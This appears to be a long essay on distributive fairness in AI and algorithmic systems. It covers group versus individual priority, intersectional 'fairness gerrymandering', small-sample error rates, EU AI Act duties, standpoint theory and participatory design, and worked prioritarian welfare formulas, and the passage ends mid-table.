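Maximin rates the two distributions equally, since the lowest wage is €10 in both. Leximin does too, though it breaks maximin's ties by comparing the next worst-off, and so on upward. Hertweck and colleagues think that anyone who cares about the worst-off should also care about structural injustice and prefer the mixed distribution. They suggest comparing the worst-off 5% of each group, because a single worst-off person could be an outlier.

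This example relies heavily on the assumption that the two groups are equally talented and motivated. If they are, the split distribution is strong evidence that group B has had worse opportunities. Without that assumption, someone who cares only about individuals could reply that it makes no difference which group the person on €10 belongs to. The two checks can also disagree, because the distribution that is best for the worst-off may be less even between groups. Hertweck and colleagues call how to balance them a moral question. One of their options is to insist on fairness between groups first and then do the best for the worst-off. But a demand for equality can lead to levelling down, which means reaching equality by making some people worse off and nobody better off, so they also consider setting a minimum for every group.

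### Does group priority help the wrong people?

A common objection to ranking groups is that it helps the better-off members of poor groups and misses the poor members of rich ones. Suppose a city has two districts of 1,000 residents each, Riverside with 400 poor residents and Hillside with 100. If the city gives free broadband to everyone in Riverside because its average income is lower, 600 of the 1,000 people it helps are not poor, and it misses a fifth of the city's poor.

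The objection is correct about both errors, but assessing individuals produces errors too. A test that missed 44% of poor residents, the lowest share in the Australian aid agency's report on models like Kenya's, would reach 280 of the city's 500, while the Riverside rule would reach 400. The test might waste less money on people who aren't poor, however. If the poor were spread evenly across the two districts, the Riverside rule would reach only 250.

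The objection also assumes that the group is a stand-in for low well-being. In the police searches, people are harmed through their membership in the group. A rich Black woman is presumably about as likely as a poor one to come up as a false match, so helping Black women as a group does not waste effort on her. But in the hospital case, ranking individual patients by illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of places that went to Black patients, without any rule about race.

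### Combinations of groups

A developer who compares groups also has to decide which groups to compare. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) describe a system that flags every Black man and every white woman, and nobody else. If it assesses 100 Black men, 100 Black women, 100 white men and 100 white women, it flags half of each gender and half of each race. Checking race and gender separately therefore shows no disparity, even though the combination of the two completely determines who is flagged. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party, and it can happen by accident.

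In their experiments, standard training methods produced similar violations on real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a 2019 follow-up that found common methods for making systems fair often passed the test for each single group but failed it for combinations of groups. Counting biases separately therefore isn't enough. Vic Womens Trust's *Gender and AI* (2026) cites a finding that more than a quarter of 133 AI systems showed both gender and racial bias, but that figure doesn't measure how those systems treated women from ethnic minorities.

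No imperfect system can treat every possible group equally, because the people it gets wrong are themselves a group, with an error rate of 100%. Kearns and colleagues require equal treatment only for groups that a reasonably simple rule can pick out from characteristics such as race and sex. There are still a great many of these, since eighteen yes-or-no characteristics give 262,144 combinations.

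Finding the worst-treated combination of characteristics is provably computationally hard in the worst case, because it is equivalent to a known hard problem in machine learning. But ordinary training programs often solve such problems well in practice, so developers can use them to search for the worst-treated groups. In one test, researchers roughly equalised false positive rates across groups defined by 18 characteristics in a dataset on crime in American communities, and the resulting system still made useful predictions.

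Their measure multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population, so a gap of 50 percentage points for 1% of people counts the same as a gap of one point for half of them. This makes statistical sense, because nobody can measure the rate for a tiny group reliably. But it also means that a large gap for a small group can barely affect the result. Averages have the same problem, which is why people began comparing groups.

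### Small groups and chance

Suppose a system makes 8 errors about the 40 members of a small group, a rate of 20%, and 400 errors about 4,000 other people, a rate of 10%. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible true rates, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. The interval runs from about 10% to 35% for the small group and from about 9% to 11% for the large group. The small group's true error rate may be no higher than everyone else's, or more than three times as high.

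If the small group's true rate were 10%, chance would produce eight or more errors about 4% of the time. A developer who checks 50 groups of 40 people, all with a true rate of 10%, should therefore expect about two of them to have a recorded rate of 20% or more. This makes it risky to always help the group with the highest recorded rate. Small groups' rates vary the most by chance, so the rule will tend to pick small groups that were merely unlucky.

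The best remedy is more data. With 400 people and the same 20% rate, the interval would narrow to between 16% and 24%. A small sample can be enough when the gap is as large as the one the National Physical Laboratory found for Black women.

When more data aren't available, statisticians often pull a small group's rate towards the overall rate. For example, if a developer gives the overall rate of 10% the same weight as data from 40 more people, her estimate for the small group becomes 12 errors among 80, or 15%. This makes her less likely to mistake chance variation for a real difference, but it assumes that the small group probably resembles everyone else, and people who expect technology to fail marginal groups will reject that assumption. How long to wait for better evidence should depend on the stakes. The developer can wait if the system recommends films, but if it sends police to people's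 doors, a real possibility of a 35% error rate is a good reason to hold it back.

### When nobody has recorded the group

Developers often don't know who belongs to which group. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) surveys the reasons and remedies. Privacy law restricts the collection of data such as ethnicity and religion. Some people also withhold information, for example job applicants who fear discrimination in a field dominated by the opposite sex.

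Ignoring group membership doesn't solve the problem, as the hospital case showed. Developers can instead guess membership from related facts, such as where a person lives. If those facts are only weakly related to membership, developers may overestimate or underestimate the bias. But a substitute can also be better than the official category. Gender Shades, a study of facial analysis software, grouped people by skin type because racial labels vary between places and over time.

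A bolder approach does without groups. In 2018 Tatsunori Hashimoto and colleagues worried that people whom a system serves badly would stop using it, leaving less data about people like them and making the system worse for those of them who stayed. Their solution is to reduce the average error of the worst-served tenth of users, whoever they are. This limits the average error of every group that makes up at least a tenth of users, because no such group can have a higher average error than the worst-served tenth. Minimax training, which makes the highest group error rate as low as possible, has a similar aim but usually requires the developer to know the groups.

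Wang and colleagues list many later methods of this kind and warn that the worst-served people may simply be those the system happened to misclassify, including outliers with unusual or incorrect records. Improving results for these people may do little for disadvantaged communities.

Another problem with the survey's formula for "Rawlsian fairness" is that it minimises the variance between groups' average benefits. Suppose one system gives two groups benefits of 5 and 5, and another gives them 6 and 9. The formula ranks the first system higher because its variance is zero, while maximin ranks the second higher because the worse-off group gets 6 instead of 5. Developers who use the formula could end up levelling down while trying to follow Rawls.

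The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, now offers another way to fill the gap. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces Article 4a, which was added to the Act in 2026. The article lets developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit, process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data would not be enough, may not pass the sensitive data to anyone else, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. Organisations that use such systems may do the same, but this part of the article does not oblige them to look for bias. Income isn't one of the sensitive categories, so a developer who wants to know who is poor faces only the ordinary rules on personal data.

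### What Article 27 requires

Article 27 of the same Act requires some organisations to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. These are public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The assessment must describe, among other things, the categories of people and groups the system is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm to them, and what the organisation will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The organisation must send the results to a regulator and update the assessment when circumstances change.

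The article is about harm from a particular system, so it concerns the people most affected by that system rather than the worst-off. It does not require an organisation to rank the affected groups, examine combinations of them or measure the system's error rate for each. A bank could perhaps comply by listing "loan applicants" as the group and "wrongful refusal" as the risk, and the regulator would then learn very little about who bears the harm.

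Much will depend on the official questionnaire, a draft of which is open for comment in the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. Advice for EU-funded researchers already goes further than the article. According to Rijo's (2026) *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, the advice rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on a four-level scale and forbids averaging across rights. This prevents a gain in one right from hiding a serious loss in another, but a single rating for each right could still average over the people affected.

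These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). One reason was a delay in preparing technical standards, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Systems already on the market or in service by the new date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

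### When two vulnerable groups conflict

Listing the affected groups does not settle what to do when their interests clash. Suppose a city is deciding whether to allow delivery robots on its pavements. The robots would bring food and medicine to 300 housebound people, saving each two hours a week of arranging help. They would also get in the way of 60 wheelchair users, who would each lose five hours a week to detours.

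Which group is most affected depends on the baseline. Before the robots arrive, only the wheelchair users stand to lose. Once the robots have been running for a year, a ban would take something away from the housebound. A city that always protects the most affected group might therefore refuse to allow the robots, but also refuse to ban them if they were already there. Ranking people by their level of well-being is less sensitive to the order of events.

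The city should first look for an option that avoids the conflict, such as allowing robots only on wide pavements. If there isn't one, it has to compare the two groups. If their members are about equally badly off, a prioritarian will reach the same answer as someone who counts everyone equally. Both would allow the robots, because the housebound gain 600 hours a week and the wheelchair users lose 300. The answer changes only if the wheelchair users are so much worse off that each of their hours counts more than twice as much as an hour for the housebound.

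Comparing whole groups can mislead here too. The worst-off person in the city may be a housebound man with no family, or a wheelchair user who would lose her only route to work. The city would also need real figures for the hours, and the best people to ask include wheelchair users who depend on deliveries.

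## Learning about harm from the people who bear it

It makes sense for a city to ask wheelchair users how long their detours take, since they are the ones who make them. Standpoint theory is the stronger claim that people in a disadvantaged social position can understand injustice better than people in a comfortable one, including experts who study injustice. Birhane's premise about epistemic privilege comes from this tradition.

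### Why position might matter

The political theorist Nancy Hartsock gave the argument its classic form in *The Feminist Standpoint* (1983). She adapted it from Marx, who thought that workers could understand capitalism better than owners. An owner can look at the labour market and see free people agreeing on a price, but a worker also knows that after the agreement she has to do as she is told all day. Hartsock argued that raising children and running homes likewise gives women a view of society that men who rely on this work can easily miss.

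There are ordinary reasons to expect this. People who bear a harm run into it again and again, while people who benefit from it have little reason to look. Subordinates also have to study the people with power over them, who seldom need to study their subordinates. In a 1986 essay, Collins described Black domestic workers as "outsiders within". They saw white families up close and then went home to communities those families knew little about, so they could compare the two.

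A more recent example is a widely used collection of more than 28,000 three-second podcast clips for teaching computers to recognise stuttering. The people who labelled the clips had learned about stuttering from written descriptions and sample clips, and apparently none of them stuttered. Tang, Li and Wu (2026), in *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation*, report that researchers who do stutter later checked 2,621 of the clips and changed the labels on more than a quarter. The original annotators had often mistaken an ordinary pause or filler word for a stutter. In the paper's own workshops, people who stutter described listening for changes in breathing, which fluent listeners tend to ignore. Nobody has an independent record of what the podcast speakers were experiencing, so the new labels can't be proved right, but the people who made them had much better grounds for their judgments.

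Those researchers were also experts in speech technology, which fits the theory. Hartsock did not think that oppression automatically produces understanding. Powerful people shape everyone's schools, newspapers and laws, so oppressed people often see their own situation in their rulers' terms. They have to reach a different view through analysis and political struggle, which is why she called a standpoint an achievement.

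The philosopher Miranda Fricker, whose work Kwak and Stefflbauer use to defend Birhane, describes the case of Carmita Wood in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). In the 1970s Wood left her job at Cornell University because a professor kept molesting her. When she claimed unemployment benefit, she struggled to explain why she had left, gave "personal" reasons and lost the claim. Later she met other women with similar stories, and together they settled on the term "sexual harassment". Wood needed the group's help to recognise her experience as a common injustice.

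Sandra Harding, a philosopher of science, argued that researchers should start from questions that arise in the lives of marginalised people, and examine their own assumptions as critically as they examine the evidence. She called this strong objectivity. Privileged researchers can practise it too, and starting from someone's life doesn't mean accepting everything that person says about it.

Discussion changes what people report. In a Montréal project, 12 residents rated photographs of streets alone and then discussed them in small groups. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026) reports that the groups' ratings were not simply the average of their members' ratings, because people noticed new details and reinterpreted the criteria. A questionnaire that people fill in alone would have missed these later ratings, though they were not necessarily more accurate.

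### Evidence and authority

"Listen to the most affected" can mean that decision-makers should seek out these people's testimony as evidence and believe it unless they have good reason not to. It can also mean that the most affected should have the authority to decide, or share in deciding, what happens.

Standpoint theory mainly supports treating testimony as evidence. If wheelchair users understand the harm of blocked pavements better than planners do, planners should generally trust them on how bad it is. But wheelchair users are not necessarily the best judges of how to weigh that harm against the needs of housebound people, whose lives they may know no better than planners do.

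The case for authority has a different basis. A patient may refuse an operation because it is her body, even though her surgeon knows far more about it. Similarly, one can argue that an institution should not impose a system on people who depend on it without giving them a say, even if they often misjudge its effects. But this argument applies to everyone the decision binds, including the housebound, so it supports sharing the decision more readily than giving the group with the most to lose the last word.

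### Where testimony can mislead

Members of a group disagree. Tang and colleagues found that people who stutter and therapists who specialise in stuttering often hear the same speech differently. Standpoint theory allows for this, and Harding expected the views of marginalised people to be varied and even contradictory. It is still worth hearing from all of them, just as accident investigators want to hear from every witness even when their accounts conflict.

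Disagreement within the group is a more serious problem for giving it authority. Suppose the city lets its 60 wheelchair users decide about the delivery robots and they split 40 to 20. If the city follows the 40, it puts the majority first within a group it consulted because majorities tend to overlook its members. The 20 may well be the people with the most severe disabilities.

People also adapt to bad conditions, so their own reports can understate how badly off they are. The economist Amartya Sen's standard example, in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), is a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as ill or indifferent. Only about one in forty widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region. A government that relied on these answers would have given the widowers priority for medical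 care.

This objection is weaker than it seems, because people who have adapted to their situation mostly err by under-reporting harm. Their complaints are therefore, if anything, stronger evidence than usual, though their silence proves little. Serene Khader argues in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) that people who seem to accept a bad arrangement are often making the best of limited options. An interviewer can check for this by asking what they would want if better options were available. Without such a check, officials could dismiss any inconvenient opinion as adaptation. Adaptation poses a greater risk if the group has a veto, since people who expect nothing better may approve a poor system.

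As Birhane grants, some algorithmic harms are invisible to the people who suffer them. No patient in the American hospital study could have noticed that the algorithm ranked her below healthier White patients, because she saw neither her score nor theirs. Comparing stories, as Wood proposes, might not have helped either, since patients would have needed thousands of medical records to find the pattern.

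The best reply is that testimony can tell investigators where to look. Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò's *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* describes the water crisis in Flint, Michigan. In 2014 the city switched its water supply, and within a month residents reported discoloured, foul-smelling tap water. The state's environmental agency insisted the water was safe and later produced a report that kept the recorded lead level within the legal limit by leaving out two contaminated samples. Lead has no smell, so the residents could not have shown it was there by describing their water. They recruited scientists with laboratories and handed out sampling kits to their neighbours, and the tests proved them right. This supports treating testimony as evidence, though it often needs other evidence to complete it.

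### Who gets into the room

Táíwò's essay is best known for a different objection. A journalist called Helen once offered him a story she was working on because she did not know what it was like to be Black. Táíwò is Black, but he is also a professor and the son of skilled immigrants from Nigeria, and he did not grow up in the kind of poor neighbourhood Helen had in mind. He points out that the advantages separating him from the people in the story also made him likely to be offered it.

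Prison, poverty and lack of internet access keep the most affected people off most panels and advisory boards, so whoever gets in is likely to be unrepresentative in the respects that matter. Deferring to whoever is present then gives a group's most advantaged members control of its agenda, which Táíwò calls elite capture. He thinks deference also harms the people who defer, because it lets them avoid responsibility for their own judgements.

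How much this matters depends on the harm. A Black barrister can speak about false matches in police searches because her income doesn't protect her from them. She may find it easier to get the police to correct the mistake, though, and she knows much less about having a benefit claim stopped. An organisation should therefore choose people for their exposure to the particular harm, and treat a shared identity as a rough guide at most.

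Táíwò accepts the basic claims of standpoint theory and concedes that deferring is often better than what people did before, but he objects to deference as a default. He proposes building new "rooms", as the people of Flint did, where those who bear a harm work with people who have the skills and equipment to prove it and the power to stop it. His argument supports changing who takes part, but weakens the case for giving authority to individual representatives.

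### Recruiting and paying people

In *Design Justice* (2020), Sasha Costanza-Chock, a designer and scholar who is trans, describes going through airport body scanners. The officer presses a button for male or female, and the machine flags anything that does not fit the pattern for that sex. Costanza-Chock gets searched whichever button the officer presses. Costanza-Chock argues that the people a design affects should lead it, that professional designers should act more as facilitators than as experts, and that both should look for what already works in a community before inventing something. Birhane cites the book as an example of how to start from the people most affected. She adds that ordinary participatory design, which involves future users in design work, often neglects marginalized people.

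Neglect usually begins with recruitment. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) examined 37 AI projects that used participatory methods. The researchers running the projects did most of the recruiting, and they mainly recruited the system's users or the workers who produced its data. Some left out people who were harder to reach, such as the patients on whom health workers would use a tool, though those patients may well be the people it harms most.

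Commercial practice is further from the ideal. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) surveyed 130 practitioners. Although 32% said their system affected people who do not use it, only 11% involved such people. Similarly, 28% said their system affected the general public, but only 4% involved the public. Expecting a system to affect a group made no significant difference to whether developers involved that group. Their most common reasons for involving anyone were to understand people's needs and concerns and to make the product easier to use.

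Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *LIVS*, report that they recruited in Montréal through local organisations. They contacted 100 groups, including disability charities, faith groups and neighbourhood councils, and worked with 30 of them over two years. Recruiting through organisations is probably the most practical way to reach people who do not answer advertisements, but it misses people who belong to none, so Táíwò's objection still applies in a weaker form.

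The worst-off are least able to give up an evening unpaid, so payment affects who comes. The Montréal project paid participants and made its sessions and website accessible. Payment is also a matter of fairness. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2022), Mona Sloane and colleagues distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Someone who labels images for a company is working, even if the company calls it participation. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) summarises their warning against "participation-washing", in which a show of inclusion hides cheap or free labour and gives communities no real influence.

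Inviting people to take part in research can also harm them. Christina Harrington, Sheena Erete and Anne Marie Piper (2019) drew on two series of workshops with underserved communities in the United States. They argued that the design workshop, where people use sticky notes and are asked to imagine anything, is a privileged activity that can ignore a neighbourhood's history with researchers. Asking people for full accounts of painful experiences can also hurt them. A community that has told its story to several universities and seen nothing change has good reason to refuse the next request.

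### When to ask

Early participation matters because framing decisions are hard to reverse. In the 2025 survey, developers mostly involved outsiders by having them test prototypes (42%) or usability (41%). None of the ten practitioners interviewed had set a system's objectives with its users or others it affected. A tester can report that a button is confusing, but by then it is usually too late to suggest that the council shorten the form instead.

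*From Community Values to AI Design Constraints* (Hosseini, Azarbayjani and colleagues, 2026) is an example of asking earlier. The researchers surveyed 30 residents of Los Angeles County about a phone app that would estimate a home's wildfire risk from photographs, when the app existed only as sketches. Seven of the residents also joined an online town hall. Two-thirds said they would probably use the app, and 64% raised privacy or data security as a concern. About 66% said cost was the main barrier to acting on its advice. The cost barrier could change the goal, since a family that can't afford to clear its land or replace its roof may need a grant more than a risk score. But the researchers had already decided to propose an app, so even this early consultation came after they had partly framed the problem.

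Projects that advertise themselves as participatory do better. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) mapped 131 of them and found that participants helped formulate the problem in 85 but helped train the model in only 16. The collection includes only projects with a documented way for participants to influence decisions, and the searches were mainly in English and German, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary developers invite participation.

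### How much power to give

Participation can give people anything from a hearing to the final say. Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) describes eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom, through consultation, to citizen control at the top. With the delivery robots, consultation would mean that the city listens to wheelchair users and then decides alone. Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients had roughly this role, since it could advise on the city's welfare model but not block it. Sharing the decision would mean giving wheelchair users votes on the committee that writes the rules. With a veto, they could keep robots off any pavement.

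Most projects stay near the middle of the ladder. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) cites a survey of more than 80 papers in which most projects used communities as informants without giving them control. The Montréal proposal for city governance treats participation as a form of decision-making, but even there a standing panel of residents could recommend a pause, while a council committee would authorise high-impact uses.

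Pandey and Saxena stress that early participatory design in Scandinavia drew power from outside the institution. In the UTOPIA project, a trade union backed a legal agreement on new technology, so management faced consequences if it ignored the workers' views. Without similar backing, a committee member's influence depends on the goodwill of whoever set up the committee.

A veto makes most sense when a system mainly affects the group that holds the veto. *Power to the People?* (2022), which Birhane co-wrote, examines whom participation is supposed to serve. One of its cases is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that collected recordings of the Māori language from its own community to build speech tools, and kept control of the data. Its refusal to give the recordings to an outside company did little harm to anyone else. A veto over the delivery robots would be different because wheelchair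 users could block something that helps a larger number of housebound people. A veto also tends to protect existing arrangements, so if the robots are already running, wheelchair users also need the power to stop them.

### Did participation change the system?

The Montréal project is one of the few that measured this. Residents proposed 634 ideas about what makes a public space good and narrowed them down to six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. Eighteen people then compared pairs of computer-generated images of streets and squares on these criteria, and the researchers used 35,510 of their comparisons to adjust the image generator. Finally, 25 residents compared images from the adjusted and original versions:

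| Result | Comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the adjusted version | 700 | 33.3% |
| Preferred the original | 300 | 14.3% |
| No preference | 1,100 | 52.4% |

When residents had a preference, they chose the adjusted version 70% of the time, so participation changed the system in the direction they wanted. The effect is modest, since more than half of the comparisons showed no difference. The study compared the adjusted version only with the original, so it can't show whether feedback from these residents worked better than feedback from other people would have. The published margins of error, about two percentage points either way, are probably too narrow because they treat 2,100 judgements by 25 people as independent.

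*The urban right to AI* (2026) adds that two of the evaluators had joined after the workshops that set the criteria, and neither showed a clear preference. Two people are too few to prove much, but the others may have liked the adjusted images partly because they had helped set the criteria.

The adjustment also lost some of what residents had said. For each pair of images, annotators judged three of the six criteria, and the researchers reduced these judgments to a single winner by majority vote. An image that won on comfort and invitingness but lost on accessibility therefore counted as the better one, which could be the wrong answer for a wheelchair user. The researchers had consulted disability organisations about the criteria, but the later vote allowed two other criteria to override accessibility, which mattered most to many of those organisations' members.

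Pandey and Saxena looked for influence in official records instead, analysing 22 documents about three American cases: a tool that scores the risk of child maltreatment in Allegheny County, a police surveillance programme in Detroit, and Oakland's law on buying surveillance technology. In Detroit the authorities ran a formal process and documented it fully, but it changed nothing. Tawana Petty, who campaigned for years against the city's facial recognition, said she was "beyond exhausted". Oakland did better because the law required community involvement, but it has an exception for urgent circumstances, which its organisers immediately saw as a way for officials to evade it. The researchers chose the three cases because they differed, so the cases do not show how often participation fails.

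### Recognising token participation

Participation is most clearly token when nobody can name a decision it changed. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) defines participation to include only documented influence that someone can link to a change in the system or in the rules around it. It also calls for organisers to record when an expert or go-between spoke for a community, so that this isn't mistaken for hearing from the community itself.

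Another sign is that organisers have ruled out the most important answers in advance. One practitioner interviewed for the 2025 survey described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". The form at a public meeting about where to put cameras has no place for people to say they want none. Pandey and Saxena call this the legibility trap, in which institutions record input that fits their categories, such as attendance figures and coded comments, and filter out demands not to build the system at all.

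Leaving technical choices to specialists is harder to judge. *Participatory AI* (2025) found that even in projects with substantial user involvement, researchers usually chose the model's design, its training and the outcome it was meant to optimise. A farmer probably loses nothing if somebody else picks the type of neural network, but the choice of outcome determines whom the system serves. Patients could have told the American hospital, without knowing any mathematics, that spending is a poor measure of illness.

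Institutions should keep records of consultation, but they can produce a thick file of consultations that changed nothing. Part of the solution is to record what the organisers rejected as well as what they accepted. If most of a neighbourhood asked the police not to buy a system and the police bought it anyway, the file should include that fact, the reason, and the name of whoever made the decision.

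## Choosing how much priority to give

A city that knows exactly how many hours delivery robots would save housebound people and take from wheelchair users still has to decide how much weight to give each group's hours. To isolate that question, suppose a city is replacing its benefits system and has already agreed how to score the well-being of the 1,000 people who depend on it. It must choose among three designs. Under each one, all 900 people in group A would have one score and all 100 people in group B would have another.

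| | Score of each person in A | Score of each person in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design 1 | 70 | 30 | 66,000 |
| Design 2 | 68 | 45 | 65,700 |
| Design 3 | 52 | 50 | 51,800 |

Moving from design 1 to design 2, each member of A loses 2 points and each member of B gains 15. Moving from design 2 to design 3, each member of A loses another 16 points and each member of B gains another 5.

### Five rules

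In these formulas, u is a person's score and Σ means adding up over everyone.

| Rule | What it maximises | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Σ u | Design 1 |
| Weighted (prioritarian) sum | Σ f(u), where f rises more and more slowly | Design 2, if f is the square root |
| Maximin | The lowest u | Design 3 |
| Leximin | The lowest u, then the next lowest, and so on | Design 3 |
| Floor rule | Σ u, among designs where every u is at least t | Design 2, if t is 40 |

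The plain sum measures aggregate benefit. All three designs cover the same 1,000 people, so the one with the highest total also has the highest average.

The weighted sum puts each score through the function f before adding. A function that rises more and more slowly is called concave, and the square root is a simple example. Going from 30 to 31 adds 0.091 to the square root, while going from 70 to 71 adds only 0.060, so a point counts about one and a half times as much for someone on 30 as for someone on 70. The square roots add up to 8,078 for design 1, 8,092 for design 2 and 7,197 for design 3. The philosopher Richard Arneson notes in *Prioritarianism* that prioritarians are committed only to a concave curve, which leaves open how sharply it should bend.

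Leximin and maximin would rank the designs differently if the city had a fourth design that gave A 60 and B 50. Maximin would rank it equal to design 3, because the lowest score is 50 in both. Leximin would choose the fourth design, which leaves 900 people 8 points better off and nobody worse off.

The floor rule excludes design 1, because B's 30 is below 40. Designs 2 and 3 both pass, and design 2 has the higher total.

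### How sharply to bend the curve

Chen and Hooker (2021), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, describe a family of formulas that runs all the way from the plain sum to maximin. A single number, α, sets the position:

Σ u^(1−α) ÷ (1−α), or Σ log u when α is 1

Under this formula, a small gain to someone with score u is weighted by 1/u^α. When α is 0, everyone has the same weight and the formula is the plain sum. When α is 0.5, it amounts to adding up the square roots of the scores. When α is 1, someone with half your score has twice your weight. As α grows without limit, the formula approaches maximin. *Fair Influence Maximization* (2020) studies whom to inform first so that news spreads through a network. It proves that, with a similar formula, a strong enough aversion to inequality gives exactly the same choices as leximin.

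The city doesn't need to agree on an exact α. Before arguing about the number, it is worth finding out which values would change the decision. Design 1 comes out best when α is below about 0.3, design 2 when it is between about 0.3 and 17.5, and design 3 above that. At 17.5, a point for someone on 45 counts more than 1,300 times as much as a point for someone on 68, so nearly everyone who believes in some priority, but not an almost absolute one, should choose design 2.

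The formula depends on where the scale starts. Suppose the city started its scale lower, so that every score went up by 100 though the lives were the same. The plain sum and maximin would make the same choices as before, but the sum of square roots would switch from design 2 to design 1, because 130 and 170 are proportionally much closer than 30 and 70. Income has a natural zero, but a questionnaire on which people rate their lives from 1 to 10 doesn't, so a developer who takes square roots of the answers gives the worst-off a weight that nobody chose.

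A second technical point concerns what the weight applies to. Weber (2014), in an article also called *Prioritarianism*, shows that the usual slogan, that benefits matter more the worse off people are, has a bad reading as well as a good one. The bad reading multiplies a person's whole gain or loss by a weight that depends on their starting score. Suppose the weight is 1 divided by the starting score, and three people have scores of 40, 20 and 20. A first reform changes the scores to 20, 10 and 50. The two losses count for 0.5 each and the gain for 1.5, so the reform looks like an improvement. A second reform changes the scores to 20, 20 and 20. The gain counts for 1 and the loss for 0.6, so this reform also looks like an improvement. But together the two reforms lower one person's score by 20 points and help nobody, so they amount to levelling down.

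A concave curve avoids this because it weights each point according to where it lies on the scale. With a logarithmic curve, for example, the options are ranked by the product of the scores, which falls from 16,000 to 10,000 after the first reform and to 8,000 after the second.

### What a weight commits you to

Many developers will find it easier to put one weight on group B than to choose a curve. This shortcut is reasonable here because B is the worse-off group in all three designs. Design 2 gives B 1,500 more points than design 1 and A 1,800 fewer, so it is better if a point for someone in B counts more than 1.2 times as much as a point for someone in A. Design 3 gives B another 500 points and takes another 14,400 from A, so the city has to value B's points at more than 28.8 times A's to prefer it to design 2.

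These break-even weights depend on group size. If B had 121 members instead of 100, design 2 would have the highest total, and the city wouldn't need any extra weight to choose it.

One way to judge whether a weight of 1.2 or 28.8 is too high is to see what weight you already accept in a simpler case. Arneson compares Dolores, who is mentally ill and has often been homeless, with Felicity, who is rich, happy and owns around 100 yachts. He puts their lifetime well-being at 800 and 10,000. You can give a bowl of ice cream to one of them. Felicity would gain three units of well-being from it and Dolores only one, because her bad teeth hurt and she will probably drop the bowl. Arneson would still give it to Dolores, so he must think a unit counts more than three times as much for her as for Felicity.

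With the formula above, that judgement requires an α of more than about 0.43. The square root is just enough, since it gives Dolores about 3.5 times Felicity's weight, and any α that meets the requirement also favours design 2 over design 1. However, the intuition behind this test may be unreliable. It is hard to believe that a woman with 100 yachts would get three times as much out of a bowl of ice cream, and anyone who doubts it may side with Dolores without giving her any extra weight.

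### Weighting groups instead of people

Much of the work on fair algorithms applies these rules to group averages. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis, gives a prioritarian formula for two groups:

k × (average of the worst-off group) + (average of the better-off group), with k greater than 1

Maximin then means choosing the highest average for the worst-off group, which is the same as making k infinite. The floor rule requires every group's average to reach a threshold.

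The formula leaves out the size of the groups. Even with k at 1, which is supposed to mean no priority, design 2 scores highest, with 113 against 100 for design 1 and 102 for design 3, although its total is lower than design 1's.

| | Weight on each person in B | Weight k on B's average |
|---|---|---|
| Design 2 beats design 1 | Above 1.2 | Above 0.13 |
| Design 3 beats design 2 | Above 28.8 | Above 3.2 |

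The two columns differ by a factor of nine because A has nine times as many members as B. Giving the two averages equal weight therefore gives each member of B nine times the weight of a member of A. If B had 10 members and A had 990, the factor would be 99. A developer who sets k at 2, intending to count the worst-off double, could unknowingly be giving each of them 18 times the weight of a member of A in the first case, or 198 times in the second.

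Baumann uses averages because group sizes may vary a lot. This is reasonable, since a total, like an overall error rate, can hide what happens to a very small minority. Averages work well for judging whether a system treats groups comparably, but they are a poor guide to how much good it does, because they give a person more or less weight depending on the size of their group.

They also make the answer depend on how the developer draws the groups. Suppose she splits A at random into two halves and adds up three averages instead of two, with k at 1. Design 1, which used to lose to design 3 by 100 to 102, now wins by 170 to 154, though nobody's score has changed. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, avoid this problem in their own formula by multiplying each group's term by the group's share of the population. They prove that splitting a group at random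 then makes no difference.

### Where each rule goes wrong

Maximin ignores how much anyone else loses. Moving from design 2 to design 3 takes 14,400 points from A to give 500 to B. Maximin would recommend the same move if A had 9 million members, or if design 3 raised B's score only from 45 to 45.1. Leximin has the same problem, since A's scores matter only when B's are tied.

A weighted sum has the opposite problem, because it can still sacrifice a few people for the sake of many. Suppose a fifth design gives A 81 and B 0. The square roots add up to 8,100, which beats design 2's 8,092. The rule that protected B from design 1 would now leave B with 0 so that each member of A could have 13 more points than under design 2.

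A steeper curve gives more protection. With logarithms (α = 1), no gain to A could justify reducing B to 0, but the rule would allow B's score to fall to 1 if A's score reached 104. With α at 2, no gain to A could justify reducing B below about 6.5. Someone who finds the fifth design intolerable can therefore keep the weighted sum and raise α, and with α at 2 the city would still choose design 2 from the original three. Protection is still never complete, because B could fall to 7 if A gained enough.

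The floor rule's answer depends on where the floor is:

| Floor | Designs that pass | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 30 or lower | All three | Design 1 |
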